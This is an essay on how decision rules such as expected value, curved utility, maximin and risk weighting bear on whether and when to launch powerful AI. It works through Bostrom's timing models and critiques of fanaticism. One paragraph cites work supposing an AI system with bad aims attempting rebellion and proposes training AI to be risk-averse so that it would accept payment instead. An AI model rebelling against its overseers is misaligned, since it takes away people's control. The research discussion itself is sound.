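# How assumptions about risk aversion change the case for caution with AI

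## What is the gamble, and by what rules can it be judged?

Transformative AI is artificial intelligence able to change the world at least as much as the industrial revolution did. Some of the people who study it expect it to end most disease, some expect it to kill everyone, and many think either could happen. The AI safety researcher Geoffrey Irving (2026, *We Won't Know the Answers to AI's Most Important Questions*), for example, puts the chance that everyone dies at about 50%. Building it is therefore a gamble in the ordinary sense, a choice made without knowing the outcome. Critics use the word as an accusation, as when a researcher who resigned from the AI company Anthropic in September 2026 said that AI firms were "gambling with our lives" (Nolan 2026, *Anthropic researcher resigns*).

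Much of the argument about this gamble concerns the odds, but the rule a person uses to turn odds and outcomes into a choice can matter as much as what they believe about AI. Decision theory, the study of how to choose under uncertainty, has several such rules. Two people who agree on the chance of disaster and on how good success would be can still disagree about whether to go ahead if one averages over the possible outcomes and the other looks mainly at the worst.

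### The example gamble

In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2026) simplifies the choice to launching a very powerful AI now or never launching it. If people never launch it, each has 40 more years to live on average. If they launch it and it goes well, each has 1,400. If it goes badly, it kills everyone at once. This outcome is called doom, and p is its probability.

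| Choice | Outcome | Years left per person, on average |
|---|---|---|
| Refuse | Life goes on without transformative AI | 40 |
| Accept | AI goes well (probability 1 − p) | 1,400 |
| Accept | Doom (probability p) | 0 |

Both of the larger figures are rough. Life expectancy at birth is about 73 years worldwide and the median person is a little over 30, and Bostrom rounds the difference to 40. The 1,400 comes from the death rate of healthy people in their early twenties in rich countries, about 0.07% a year. If medicine could keep everyone at that rate permanently, the average person would live another 1/0.0007 years, or roughly 1,400. People would still die, mostly from accidents and violence. Half would die within about 970 years, while a few would live for several thousand. In a note on the forum version of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom advises readers not to fixate on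 the specific numbers. That seems right. The numbers are useful because with them we can apply several rules to the same case.

The 40 years matter as much as the 1,400, because refusing does not keep anyone alive forever. Bostrom therefore compares the choice to risky surgery for a fatal illness rather than to Russian roulette.

The example leaves out a lot, including partial catastrophes in which AI kills, say, a third of humanity or leaves people alive but powerless. Bostrom suggests in a footnote that p could stand for the expected share of the population that dies. A 10% chance that everyone dies would then count the same as the certain death of one person in ten. Each person's chance of survival is the same in both cases, but only the first could end the human species.

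The example also leaves out future people. Bostrom takes a person-affecting view, which counts only the interests of people who already exist. An impersonal view also counts people who may exist in future. On that view, the 0 in the table badly understates the loss, because doom would also prevent all later generations from existing. The 40 is too low as well, because people who refuse the gamble may still have many generations of descendants. Finally, the example assumes that a year of life after AI arrives is no better than a year now, and few enthusiasts for the technology would agree.

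### Expected value, utility and maximin

A much smaller bet can show how the rules work. Someone holds a ticket that pays $20 if a coin lands heads and nothing if it lands tails. A friend offers to buy it for $9.

Expected value is the sum of the values of the possible outcomes, each multiplied by its probability. For the ticket, that is 0.5 × $20 + 0.5 × $0 = $10. A holder who goes by expected value turns down the friend's offer of $9 because it is less than $10.

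In 1738 the mathematician Daniel Bernoulli considered the same bet with bigger sums, a ticket that cost 9,000 ducats and had an even chance of paying 20,000 or nothing. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on expected utility, *Normative Theories of Rational Choice*, recounts his answer that a rich man could sensibly buy the ticket but a pauper could not. Since the odds and prizes are the same for both, the difference must lie in what the money is worth to each of them.

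A utility function expresses that worth in numbers by turning amounts of a good, such as dollars or years of life, into utilities. The chooser compares the options by their expected utility instead of by expected dollars. Suppose the ticket holder's utility is the square root of the money. The ticket's expected utility is 0.5 × √20, or about 2.2, and the utility of the friend's $9 is √9 = 3, so this holder sells. With the square root, each extra dollar adds less utility than the one before, so the function's graph flattens as it rises. Economists call the speed of that decline "curvature" and write it as γ. When γ is 0, there is no decline, and maximising expected utility is the same as maximising expected value.

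The exact utilities matter, even when everyone agrees on the order of preference. In the encyclopedia's example, a walker must decide whether to carry an umbrella when the chance of rain is 60%. If a dry walk with the umbrella has a utility of 5, a soaking 0, and a dry walk with free hands 10, then taking the umbrella is worth 5 and leaving it is worth 0.4 × 10 = 4. If the three utilities are instead 4, 2 and 8, the walker still ranks the outcomes in the same order, but taking the umbrella is worth 4 and leaving it is worth 0.6 × 2 + 0.4 × 8 = 4.4, so the walker should leave it at home. Likewise, everyone agrees that 1,400 years are better than 40 and that 40 are better than none, but that ranking alone is not enough to determine whether to accept the AI gamble.

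Under maximin, the chooser compares the worst possible outcome of each option and takes the option whose worst outcome is best. Keeping the ticket could leave the holder with $0, while selling it guarantees at least $9, so the holder sells. The holder would also sell for one cent, even if the coin landed heads 99 times in 100, because the rule doesn't use probabilities. Mandle (2015), in *Maximin rule of choice*, calls it an extremely risk-averse standard and notes that John Rawls, the political philosopher most associated with it, did not think it was a suitable guide in general.

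We can compare these rules by asking how likely tails on a biased coin can become before the holder should take the $9. Under expected value, the threshold is 55%, since 0.45 × $20 = $9. With the square-root utility, it is about 33%. Under maximin, the holder should take the $9 if there is any chance of tails. For the AI gamble, the corresponding number is the break-even risk, which is the highest probability of doom at which someone who follows a given rule still accepts.

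### Two kinds of risk aversion

Economists call people risk-averse about a good if they prefer a sure amount of it to a gamble with the same average. This definition covers only what people choose, and they can have at least two quite different reasons for choosing that way. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on rivals to expected utility, *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* (2022), illustrates them with two coffee drinkers who would both rather have one cup for certain than toss a coin for two cups or none. One cannot tolerate a second cup. The other would enjoy the second just as much as the first, but will not risk a guaranteed cup without the chance of a much bigger gain.

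The philosopher Richard Pettigrew (2022) gives a cleaner, numerical example in *Should longtermists recommend hastening extinction rather than delaying it?* Sheila is a birdwatcher choosing between two nature reserves. At one she is sure to see 49 new species. At the other she will see 100 if the migration has not started and none if it has, and she thinks the chances are even. Each new species gives her exactly as much pleasure as the last. The risky reserve therefore has an expected value of 50 species' worth of pleasure, against 49 for the safe one. Yet Pettigrew thinks it quite rational for her to choose the safe reserve.

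Curved utility cannot explain that choice, because Pettigrew stipulates that Sheila's utility is not curved. An imaginary friend whose pleasure grows only with the square root of the number of new birds seen would also play safe, but for a different reason. For the friend, 49 sightings are worth 7 and the gamble is worth 0.5 × 10 = 5, because the second fifty birds add little pleasure. Sheila would enjoy the second fifty as much as the first, but she gives the possibility of a birthday with no new birds more weight than its probability of one half. If she gives the bad outcome a weight of 0.55 and the good one 0.45, the gamble is worth 0.45 × 100 = 45 to her, which is less than the 49 from the safe option.

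The best-developed theory of risk weighting is the philosopher Lara Buchak's risk-weighted expected utility, in which the weight of an outcome depends on both its probability and where it ranks between worst and best. In *Respect for others' risk attitudes and the long-run future*, Mogensen (2022) reserves "risk aversion" for the general dislike of spread in some good and uses "risk avoidance" for the extra weight on bad outcomes. Other writers use "risk aversion" for both.

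Not everyone accepts this distinction. In orthodox decision theory, as Mogensen explains, people can be risk-averse about a good only because extra amounts of it are worth less and less to them. Many economists also treat utility as just the numbers that reproduce a person's choices, and one of them could reply that Sheila's utility for birds must be curved, whatever she says about her pleasure. No single choice can refute this reply, but it works less well for choices across several bets, because some common patterns of choice fit no utility function.

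Bostrom gives an example closer to the AI case. Few people would accept a coin flip that doubles their remaining lifespan on heads and kills them on tails, even with an extra year added. For someone with 40 years left, the flip has an expected value of 0.5 × 80 = 40 years, the same as not playing, so the extra year should make it worth taking. Bostrom models the reluctance with a curved utility function, in which years 41 to 80 are worth less than the first 40. But a person could value those later years just as much and still refuse, as Sheila would, so the refusal fits both explanations equally well.

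The two explanations give increasingly different results as the prize grows. If each extra year is worth less than the one before, a success that brings ten times as many years is worth much less than ten times as much. If the person instead gives more weight to the bad outcome, ten times as many years are still worth ten times as much, but the value of success is multiplied by a smaller weight. The difference is large when the prize is 1,400 years or the whole future of humanity.

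The risk attitudes discussed so far are those of the people who choose. AI systems also have measurable attitudes to risk, but these are a separate subject. In *Benchmarking AI risk behaviors*, Mikaelson, Adragna and colleagues (2026) had language models choose between various sure amounts and a ticket much like the one above, with an even chance of 20 tokens or nothing. OpenAI's GPT-4.1 was indifferent between the ticket and about 7.6 sure tokens. For the later GPT-5.6 the figure was about 9.5, close to the ticket's expected value of 10. *Risk-Averse AIs* (2026) argues for training AI systems to be risk-averse about resources, so that a system with bad aims would prefer a modest payment to a small chance of successful rebellion. If that worked, it would lower p, but people would still need a rule for deciding how high a p to accept.

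### Who can refuse, and what counts as caution

The example gamble is optional because the chooser can decline it and keep the 40 years. In a forced gamble, somebody will launch the AI anyway, and the chooser can only change the risk. The same technology can be an optional gamble for one party and a forced one for another. According to Philstar (2026), Anthropic said in June 2026 that a worldwide slowdown would probably be a good thing, but that if a single company stopped, its rivals would race ahead. The gamble is close to forced for that company, but still optional for the major companies and governments acting together.

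Whether they would act together depends partly on their incentives. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026) models two rival states, one ahead of the other. Each compares what it could lose in a catastrophe with what it expects to gain from the race. For some parameter values, both find it rational to pause. For others, both would prefer a joint pause to a joint race, but each fears that the other will use the pause to win.

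"Caution" is also ambiguous, because people use it for three different policies. In the surgery comparison, these correspond to declining the operation, postponing it until surgeons have a safer method, and paying for a better surgeon.

Declining the gamble means refusing to build the AI at all. *Governments Must Prohibit Superintelligent AI While We Still Can* (Miotti, 2026) calls for a ban on superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than any human.

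Waiting means building superintelligence later, when it may be safer. In July 2026, more than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies asked the US government to help develop the means to slow AI down if necessary (Nolan, 2026, *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*). The AI Futures Project, a research nonprofit, wants to delay superintelligence until 2040. Its researchers do not think anyone can prevent it altogether, according to Axios' *First look* (2026). Waiting has a downside even if it works, because people keep dying in the meantime.

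Making AI safer means giving up money, computing power or some of the AI's usefulness to lower p. Economists have studied this kind of trade in health spending. Bostrom cites a 2007 paper by Robert Hall and Charles Jones, which starts from the fact that as people get richer, extra consumption is worth less and less to them, while extra years of life keep their value. Richer societies therefore spend a larger share of their income on staying alive.

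A person can consistently favour one of these policies and oppose another. Someone who thinks it would be a tragedy never to build transformative AI may still want to wait ten years for it, or to spend a fortune on making it safe. In practice, though, a wait may turn into a refusal. *Despite the risks, this is the best chance to jump* (wolajacy, 2026) argues that investment would dwindle during a pause and be hard to restart. Paying for safety does not carry that danger, and unlike refusal it remains possible when the gamble is forced.

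## How much risk does expected value accept, and when does it say to wait?

Someone who goes by expected value accepts the example gamble unless doom is nearly certain. If the risk of doom is p, accepting gives each person an average of (1 − p) × 1,400 years, while refusing gives 40. The two are equal when p = 1 − 40/1,400, or about 97%. Accepting gives an average of 700 years at a 50% risk of doom, and 42 years at a 97% risk.

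### Why the break-even risk is so high

The break-even risk depends only on the ratio between the two lifespans. If success brought a million years instead of 1,400, the break-even risk would rise only slightly, from 97% to 99.996%. But if AI did not affect ageing and gave people 60 years instead of the 40 they would have without it, the break-even risk would fall to just 33%.

Bostrom also allows for life getting better as well as longer. Launching now raises quality-adjusted life expectancy, which weights each year by how good it is, if

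p < 1 − (q0 × m1) / (q1 × m0)

Here m0 is the yearly death rate without the new AI, and m1 is the yearly death rate after a successful launch. The quality of a year of life is q0 before the launch and q1 after it. In the example, m0 is 1/40, or 2.5%, and m1 is 1/1,400, or about 0.07%. If quality stays the same, the break-even risk is again 97%. If life after AI is twice as good, it is 98.6%, and if life is ten times as good, 99.7%. Quality makes more difference when the gain in years is small. In the 60-year case, doubling quality raises the break-even risk from 33% to 67%.

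Opponents of building superintelligence often compare it to Russian roulette, and Bostrom replies with his surgery analogy. Someone with 40 years left who plays roulette with one bullet in six chambers loses almost seven years on average and gains nothing, while declining to play is safe. Bostrom's patient has advanced heart disease and can expect to live only several more months. The risk of dying on any given day is small, but it adds up. Bypass surgery could kill the patient, but if it works it brings many healthy years, so the patient could sensibly accept a risk much higher than one in six. Bostrom thinks humanity is in the patient's position, with about 170,000 people dying every day.

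The analogy works best if there is no other treatment. A reader on the forum LessWrong, where Bostrom posted the paper, complained that it treats life extension without superintelligence as a side case. If ordinary medical research raised the 40 years to 400, the break-even risk would drop to 71%. Bostrom agrees that such progress would favour a later launch. In one of his examples, people become confident that the rate of age-related decline will fall by 90% within five years. It might then make sense to wait 50 years to launch, since most people could expect to live to see it.

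The 97% also depends on counting a year in the distant future as much as next year. Suppose people care 3% less about each successive year, a rate Bostrom calls medium. The 1,400-year life is then worth only about 33 undiscounted years and the 40-year life about 18, so the break-even risk falls to about 44%. At that discount rate, someone who strictly follows expected value and counts only people alive today would refuse a coin flip between doom and a 1,400-year life.

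### When is it better to launch later?

So far the choice has been between now and never. Suppose the chooser can also wait while researchers make the AI safer, that the risk of doom is 50% today, and that each year safety research removes a tenth of the remaining risk.

Waiting one year lowers the risk from 50% to 45%, which adds five percentage points to everyone's chance of surviving the launch. During that year 2.5% of people die, and about half of them would otherwise have gone on to a very long life, so the deaths offset a little over one point of the gain. The first year of waiting is clearly worth it. But each year of research removes a tenth of the remaining risk, so the reduction shrinks every year while the death rate stays the same. Expected value favors launching once another year of waiting would lose as much as it gains.

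Bostrom's formula for this point is

t* = (1/r) × ln[p0(m0 + r) / (m0 − m1)]

where t* is the best wait in years, p0 is the risk of doom today, r is the rate at which research shrinks the risk, and ln is the natural logarithm. A fall of 10% a year corresponds to an r of about 0.105. In this case the expression in square brackets comes to about 2.7, its logarithm is 0.99, and dividing by 0.105 gives a wait of 9.4 years. If the expression in brackets is 1 or less, it is best to launch immediately.

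After 9.4 years the risk falls to about 19%, close to the odds of Russian roulette. Launching then gives a life expectancy of about 910 years, compared with 700 for launching today. So even on assumptions that favour AI this strongly, someone who goes by expected value would turn down an immediate launch at a 50% risk, but would still launch once the risk had fallen to about 19%.

Rearranging the formula gives the risk at which to launch, (m0 − m1)/(m0 + r). This threshold does not depend on the starting risk, so whether the risk is 99% or 20% today, the chooser should wait until it falls to 19% and then launch. People who reran the model every year would eventually launch, because the risk keeps falling while the threshold stays fixed. This answers another LessWrong reader's worry that they would get the same delay every time and never launch.

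| Share of remaining risk that research removes each year | Risk at which to launch | Wait if the risk is 50% today | Wait if the risk is 95% today |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 97% | none | none |
| 1% | 69% | none | 31 years |
| 10% | 19% | 9.4 years | 15.5 years |
| 50% | 3.4% | 3.9 years | 4.8 years |
| 90% | 1.0% | 1.7 years | 2.0 years |
| 99% | 0.5% | 1 year | 1.1 years |

(Bostrom's own table has 14.3 years where this one has 31. A reader who recoded the model spotted the mistake, and the formula bears the reader out.)

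The table shows why both very slow and very fast progress lead to short waits. If research removes only 1% of the risk each year, the first year of waiting lowers the risk from 50% to 49.5%, which is too little to justify the deaths during that year. If research removes 90% a year, waiting for a much lower risk is worthwhile, but it takes less than two years. Starting from a 50% risk, the best wait is always under ten years, and it is longest when research removes 7% or 8% of the risk each year.

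The model assumes a constant death rate, which makes these waits too short. A rate of 2.5% a year gives an average of 40 remaining years of life, but 170,000 deaths a day is only about 0.8% of the world's population a year. The real rate for people alive today starts low and climbs as they age. If it stayed at 0.8%, the formula would give a wait of about 20 years in the example and a risk at launch of about 6%. The right wait for the actual population is between 9.4 and 20 years.

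A bigger problem is that nobody knows how fast research reduces the risk, or whether it does so at a steady rate. In Bostrom's later models, progress is moderate until a system capable of superintelligence exists, then speeds up for a while because researchers can study the system itself. A pause is most valuable at that stage. Bostrom's advice is "swift to harbor, slow to berth", and the pauses in these models usually last from a few months to a few years. The models also use a curved utility function, which lengthens the pauses somewhat. Bostrom then adds safety tests with uncertain results. The best launch date then depends on those results, so the chooser should launch early if the system keeps passing and hold back if it keeps failing.

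Waiting may also carry dangers that the basic model leaves out. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026) models a lab that pauses to do safety research. An extra month of research makes later development safer, but it also exposes the world to danger during that month. The extra month is worthwhile only if it reduces the later risk by more than the risk it adds. And if the lab's computing power keeps growing during the pause, development may be faster when it resumes than when it stopped.

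### How the answer changes when future people count

All these calculations take the person-affecting view. Under the impersonal view, the rule is still to maximize expected value, but waiting sacrifices much less of it. Someone who dies during the wait loses the chance of a very long life, but the long-run future of humanity is lost only if everyone dies.

A 2021 model by Binder, which Bostrom cites, assumes that the only aim is to get humanity safely to a good long-term future. A successful AI launch achieves this, and a failed one causes extinction. While people wait, they face a constant risk of extinction from something else, such as nuclear war or an engineered pandemic. Under these assumptions, they should wait as long as the chance of a successful launch is growing by a larger percentage each year than the yearly chance of extinction from other causes.

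If research removes about 10% of the launch risk each year and the background danger is 0.1% a year, they should hold out until the launch risk is about 1%. Starting from 50%, that takes about 38 years. The algebra is nearly the same as Bostrom's, so the main change is the yearly cost of waiting:

| What the chooser wants to avoid while waiting | Yearly chance | Risk at which to launch | Wait if the risk is 50% today |
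|---|---|---|---|
| A person's own death | 2.5% | 19% | 9.4 years |
| Human extinction from other causes | 0.1% | about 1% | about 38 years |

The background danger is a guess, and the answer is sensitive to it. If it were 1% a year, expected value would favor launching once the risk from launching fell to about 9%. *Existential Risk and Growth* (Trammell and Aschenbrenner, 2024) cites an estimate that natural disasters have less than a 1 in 870,000 chance of wiping out humanity in a given year. If natural disasters were the only other danger, the wait would be about a century.

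Binder concludes from the gap between the two rows that publishing safety research could make extinction more likely. Suppose researchers find a technique that cuts the launch risk from 25% to 15%. A group that counts only its own members' lives would have waited at 25% but will launch at 15%, even though that risk is still far too high for humanity as a whole.

Bostrom's 2003 paper *Astronomical Waste* makes the general case for putting safety ahead of speed. It first argues for hurrying, because the universe could support an enormous number of happy lives and each year of delay in settling it permanently loses some of them. But the universe's resources will last for billions of years. If the future is a billion years long, a delay of ten million years loses about 1% of its value, and one extra percentage point of extinction risk loses the same amount in expectation. It is therefore worth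 waiting up to ten million years to lower the risk by one point. Since any realistic delay would last years or decades, even a tiny reduction in risk can justify it.

This is a strong argument for waiting but a weaker one for never building AI. On the impersonal view, the break-even risk for choosing between now and never is one minus the ratio of the future's value without AI to its value with AI. If the future without AI could be nearly as good and as long, the break-even risk is close to zero. If AI would make the future ten times as valuable, it is 90%. In Binder's model, people should always launch AI eventually, because a constant background danger, however small, is certain to kill everyone in the end. An expected-value case for never building AI must therefore also assume that people can make the world safe without it, or that successful AI would add little value.

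### Does going slower make the world safer?

Binder assumes the background danger is the same every year. Trammell and Aschenbrenner instead let the danger depend on how advanced technology is, and they argue against slowing down.

In Trammell and Aschenbrenner's simplest model, each level of technology has its own yearly chance of catastrophe. Suppose humanity has to pass through a period with a 0.2% yearly risk, perhaps because many people can engineer a pandemic but vaccines are slow to arrive. The total risk is about 18% if the period lasts 100 years, but under 10% if progress is twice as fast and it lasts 50. Stopping there is the worst option, since any fixed yearly risk eventually leads to catastrophe. Even going back to a safer level would not help in the long run. Trammell and Aschenbrenner imagine a disaster that returns the world to its state in 1924, after which people would have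 to go through the nuclear standoffs again.

They give two conditions for this result. First, faster progress lowers the total only if technology eventually keeps making the world safer. Otherwise, catastrophe is certain at any speed. Second, the speed-up has to apply to everything that affects the danger. In one of their examples, dangerous technology speeds up while protective measures improve at their old pace, and the chance of long-run survival falls to zero.

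The second condition matters a lot for AI because a pause in AI that left vaccine research and other protective work running would not be the general slowdown that Trammell and Aschenbrenner's model counts against. The main danger in the example gamble comes from the launch itself, and they treat dangers of this kind separately. If each risky experiment is equally dangerous whenever people run it, running it sooner doesn't change the total risk, and never running it avoids the risk altogether. A passage quoted in a newsletter, 2PM's *Strategy* (2026), adds that faster growth raises the total risk if the danger rises more than proportionally with the pace of experiments. That could easily be true of AI if companies in a hurry test less.

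In a newer version of *Existential Risk and Growth*, Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2025) conclude that the risk-minimising growth rate is typically above zero and may be high. This is a good reason not to assume that a world without new technology is safe. But we can't infer from it whether to delay one especially dangerous technology while researchers learn to control it. Bostrom's and Binder's formulas cover that case.

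### The dispute over leaving out future people

Many critics of the 2026 paper object to its focus on people alive today, because the impersonal view changes the answer so much. In *Full speed ahead!*, Olle Haggstrom finds this focus very uncharacteristic of Bostrom, whose earlier work helped found longtermism, the view that the long-run future matters enormously. Bostrom states this limit and leaves the impersonal analysis for later. Haggstrom calls this a "deniability clause", because it lets Bostrom disown the conclusion while readers take it as advice. Haggstrom also thinks Bostrom is responsible for choosing which analysis to publish first.

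On LessWrong, Oliver Habryka argued that the paper's choice of ethical framework determines its answer and the rest adds nothing of substance. Habryka suggested that any earlier generation following the same reasoning would have risked everything on a remote chance of immortality, and that humanity would probably have died out long ago.

The objection goes too far as stated. Under the go/no-go model, people should gamble only if the chance of success is above 40/1,400, or about 3%, and no medieval elixir came close to that. But a weaker version of the objection holds. Suppose people in 1700 had been offered a 4% chance of 1,400 years of life each and a 96% chance of extinction. Under the model, they should have accepted, with no weight given to anyone born since.

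Bostrom replied that he would not endorse the person-affecting view all things considered. He treats it as one view in a "moral parliament", in which several ethical views each get some weight, and he thinks it is useful to work out what each implies. He also said that governments behave more as if they cared about their current citizens than as if they cared equally about everyone who might ever live. Habryka accepted that governments don't weigh future people equally, but said this is very different from not caring about extinction as long as everyone now alive is happy to the end of their life.

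A person doesn't have to be a longtermist to care about this. Jan Kulveit, another commenter, noted that ordinary people want their children to have happy lives and the world not to end, wishes that a count of life-years leaves out. Bostrom answered that concern for children favours a later launch but concern for ageing parents favours an earlier one, and the two may roughly cancel out. His reply covers concern for living relatives but not the wish that the world should go on, which he said belonged in the impersonal analysis he had set aside.

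One reader calculated how a modest concern for future generations would change the best wait. With a 20% risk today that falls by 10% a year, a purely self-interested person would do best to wait eight months, and life expectancy would be 1,120 years. If people would give up a tenth of that for future generations, they would wait 11 years, and the risk at launch would be about 6% instead of 19%. Each person would still expect to live for about 1,000 years. I find this the most telling of the criticisms because it works within Bostrom's model and shows that a small change in what people care about lengthens the best wait from months to about a decade.

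Another objection, raised by a reader, starts from Bostrom's footnote that p can stand for the expected share of the population that dies. A 97% risk that everyone dies is then equivalent to a deal that certainly kills 97% of people and gives 1,400 years each to the other 3%. The reader expected most people to find this deal horrifying. But the original gamble is worse for anyone who cares even slightly about future generations, because it will probably leave nobody, while the deal leaves about 240 million survivors who could rebuild.

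Bostrom replied that the go/no-go model shows only that life expectancy rises at any risk below 97%, and that it would be highly misleading to call such a risk "acceptable". There may also be a moral difference between going out and killing people and allowing technology to progress. The deal also produces extreme inequality between the survivors and the dead, which some people object to even if everyone had the same chance of surviving. The reader answered that the problem isn't confined to the simplest model. With a 50% risk today and progress of 5% a year, the best time to launch under the timing model is when the risk is 32%, which on the same reading is equivalent to killing about a third of humanity.

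Bostrom and the reader both rely on considerations that expected life-years leave out. In his replies, Bostrom appeals to inequality and to the difference between killing and letting things happen, while the reader appeals to the survival of the species. Anyone who thinks the deal is better or worse than the gamble is judging them by more than average years of life.

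## What happens when the possible gain has no upper limit?

The break-even risk for someone who maximizes expected value climbs from 97% towards 100% as the prize in the example gamble grows. If the prize is 1,400 years, they refuse a 99% risk of doom, because a 1% chance of 1,400 years is worth 14 years and refusing gives 40. They accept that risk once the prize exceeds 4,000 years.

| Years of life if AI goes well | Break-even risk |
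|---|---|
| 1,400 | 97.1% |
| 4,000 | 99% |
| 40,000 | 99.9% |
| 40 million | 99.9999% |

If the possible gain has no upper limit, a large enough gain can justify any risk short of certain loss. An AI enthusiast can therefore answer any worry about the odds by describing a better future.

An unlimited gain matters much less when people can wait. Suppose again that the risk is 50% today and that research removes a tenth of the remaining risk each year. In Bostrom's timing formula, replacing a 1,400-year life with an endless one raises the risk at which it is best to launch only from 18.6% to 19.2%, and shortens the best wait from 9.4 years to 9.1. When the possible gain is larger, people lose more by dying during the wait, but they also lose more if launching too early ends in disaster, and the two effects nearly cancel out. The rise in acceptable risk towards 100% is therefore an argument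 against refusing forever, but gives little reason to launch today.

In philosophy, fanaticism is the view that any chance of a good enough outcome, however tiny, is better than a sure modest good. *In Defense of Fanaticism* (Wilkinson 2022) gives the example of a donor with $2,000 who can either save one person from malaria for certain or fund speculative physics that might, with a probability of perhaps 1 in 10¹⁰⁰, allow infinitely many happy lives in the far future. Funding the physics has the higher expected value. A 1% chance of survival is far larger than the donor's chance of success, so a person can accept a 99% risk of doom for 5,000 years of life without being a fanatic.

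### How the same reasoning supports extreme caution

The vast value may instead lie in the future that doom would destroy. *On Two Arguments for Fanaticism* (Russell 2021) cites Bostrom's estimate, from *Astronomical Waste*, that our supercluster of galaxies could hold 10²³ people. On Bostrom's most conservative figures, cutting the risk of existential catastrophe by one part in 10²⁴ would do more good than saving 100,000 lives directly. Yet sacrificing those 100,000 people for so small a reduction would almost certainly achieve nothing.

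Suppose the future is smaller, and 10¹⁶ people will live if humanity survives, with or without AI. An extra one-in-a-million chance of extinction then means 10 billion fewer lives in expectation, more than everyone now alive. Someone who counts future people equally should refuse AI that adds this risk, even if it were certain to cure ageing whenever it didn't kill everyone. They should also wait centuries, or spend most of the world's income on safety, to remove a risk of that size.

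Fanaticism makes people reckless if they think only AI can deliver the vast value, and extremely cautious if they think humanity can reach it without AI. One person can have both attitudes. Someone who expects 40 million years of life from successful AI, and nothing comparable without it, would launch at a 99% risk if there were no alternative, but would also give up all of their remaining 40 years to lower that risk by one part in a million.

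### Double or nothing

In January 2022 the economist Tyler Cowen put a hypothetical bet of this kind to Sam Bankman-Fried in Conversations with Tyler's *Sam Bankman-Fried on Arbitrage and Altruism*. Bankman-Fried had founded the cryptocurrency exchange FTX and was then a major funder of effective altruism, a movement that tries to do as much good as possible with its money. The bet had a 51% chance of creating a second Earth somewhere else and a 49% chance of making everything disappear. Cowen asked whether Bankman-Fried would play, and keep playing.

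Bankman-Fried had just said that a utilitarian should be risk-neutral about social welfare, and he defended playing the game as a pure hypothetical. He added that the two Earths must not interact, since people from the first might have settled the second anyway, and that in real life one would have to ask how anybody knew the terms.

Each round multiplies the expected number of Earths by 0.51 × 2 = 1.02, so by expected value it is always worth playing once more.

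| Rounds played | Chance that anything is left | Earths if so | Expected number of Earths |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 51% | 2 | 1.02 |
| 10 | 0.12% | 1,024 | 1.22 |
| 35 | 1 in 17 billion | 34 billion | 2.0 |
| 100 | about 1 in 10²⁹ | about 10³⁰ | 7.2 |

After 35 rounds, the expected number of Earths has doubled, and the chance that any Earth still exists is 1 in 17 billion. There is no best place to stop, because one more round always raises the expected number by 2%. A player who never stops is certain to lose everything eventually.

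Cowen suggested that Bankman-Fried would "St. Petersburg paradox" the world into nonexistence. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The St. Petersburg Paradox* describes a game in which a player flips a coin until it lands heads and wins $2 if that takes one flip, $4 if it takes two, $8 if it takes three, and so on. Each possible result adds $1 to the expected value, so the expected value is infinite, even though the player usually wins only a few dollars. Bankman-Fried answered that the bet might instead lead to "an enormously valuable existence", but the probability of winning all of the first 100 rounds is about 1 in 10²⁹.

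Bankman-Fried's answer later came up in court. Cowen (2024), in *Be careful what you announce about your expected value maximization*, relays a report that Judge Kaplan, speaking in March 2024 in the fraud case that followed FTX's collapse, described him as willing to flip a coin over "the continued existence of life on earth". The fraud doesn't refute the reasoning. Anyone who thinks the first round is reasonable and the hundredth is mad still has to say at which round to stop, and why.

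### Reckless, timid or inconsistent

Cowen's bet is easy to refuse at the first round because it carries a 49% chance of losing everything. Beckstead and Thomas (2023), in *A paradox for tiny probabilities and enormous values*, describe a series of bets in which each step adds so little risk that refusing it looks unreasonable.

Someone on their deathbed holds a ticket for one more year of happy life. The devil offers to swap it for a ticket that gives ten years with probability 99.9%. Each later swap again multiplies the years by ten and the probability by 0.999, and each looks worth taking. After 50,000 swaps, the ticket is for a number of years written as 1 followed by 50,000 zeros, but it works less than one time in 10²¹, and the person dies that night. About 4,600 swaps are enough to reduce the chance of survival to 1%, the same chance that a 99% risk of doom leaves.

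The general argument does not assume expected value:

1. Start with any sure good, such as 40 more years of life.
2. Suppose that a big enough increase in the prize can always make up for a slight fall in its probability. Then some larger prize at 99.9% is better than the sure 40 years, a still larger one at 99.8% is better than that, and so on.
3. A finite number of these steps brings the probability down to any level above zero.
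4. If A is better than B and B is better than C, then A is better than C. So the last gamble is better than the sure 40 years.

Beckstead and Thomas call someone who accepts all four steps reckless, which means nearly the same as fanatical. Someone who rejects the second step is timid, meaning that at some point they turn down a gain, however large, to avoid a slight fall in probability. Someone who rejects the fourth has intransitive preferences, so they can like every swap and still not prefer the last ticket to the first. Beckstead and Thomas mostly leave this option aside. Its usual drawback is that someone who prefers the first ticket to the last would pay a little for each swap, pay again to get the first ticket back, and then be willing to start over.

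Beckstead and Thomas make timidity hard to defend, though it may sound sensible. Suppose a raffle gives a 10% chance of triggering a machine that saves 1,000 lives. Changing the machine so that it saves 10,000 lives 99% of the time and 999 otherwise is surely an improvement. Now suppose we make 999 more changes, each multiplying the larger number by ten and reducing the smaller by one. The raffle then has a 9.9% chance of saving a gigantic number of people, and otherwise saves nobody. Anyone who welcomes every change must prefer this raffle to the original, so a timid person must reject at least one of the changes.

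If infinite goods are possible, a reckless person prefers even the slightest chance of one to any finite good. Launching AI has some chance of leading to infinitely many happy lives, but so does refusing, because later generations might bring about such lives another way. A reckless person would therefore choose whichever option had the larger chance, and would consider the deaths of everyone alive only if the chances were equal.

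### Wilkinson's defence of fanaticism

Most people who read about the devil's tickets conclude that timidity is the lesser evil. Wilkinson distrusts that reaction because people are bad at judging small probabilities. In experiments Wilkinson cites, many respondents thought an operation with a 1% chance of permanent harm was no worse than a safe one, and others would pay nothing to insure against a 1% chance of a catastrophic loss.

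Wilkinson concedes that a critic could simply deny that bigger prizes always make up for lower odds. The stronger arguments concern things nobody can affect. It seems obvious that what happened in ancient Egypt should be irrelevant to what we do now. Wilkinson argues that people who reject fanaticism and think that what matters is the total good in the universe cannot consistently treat it as irrelevant.

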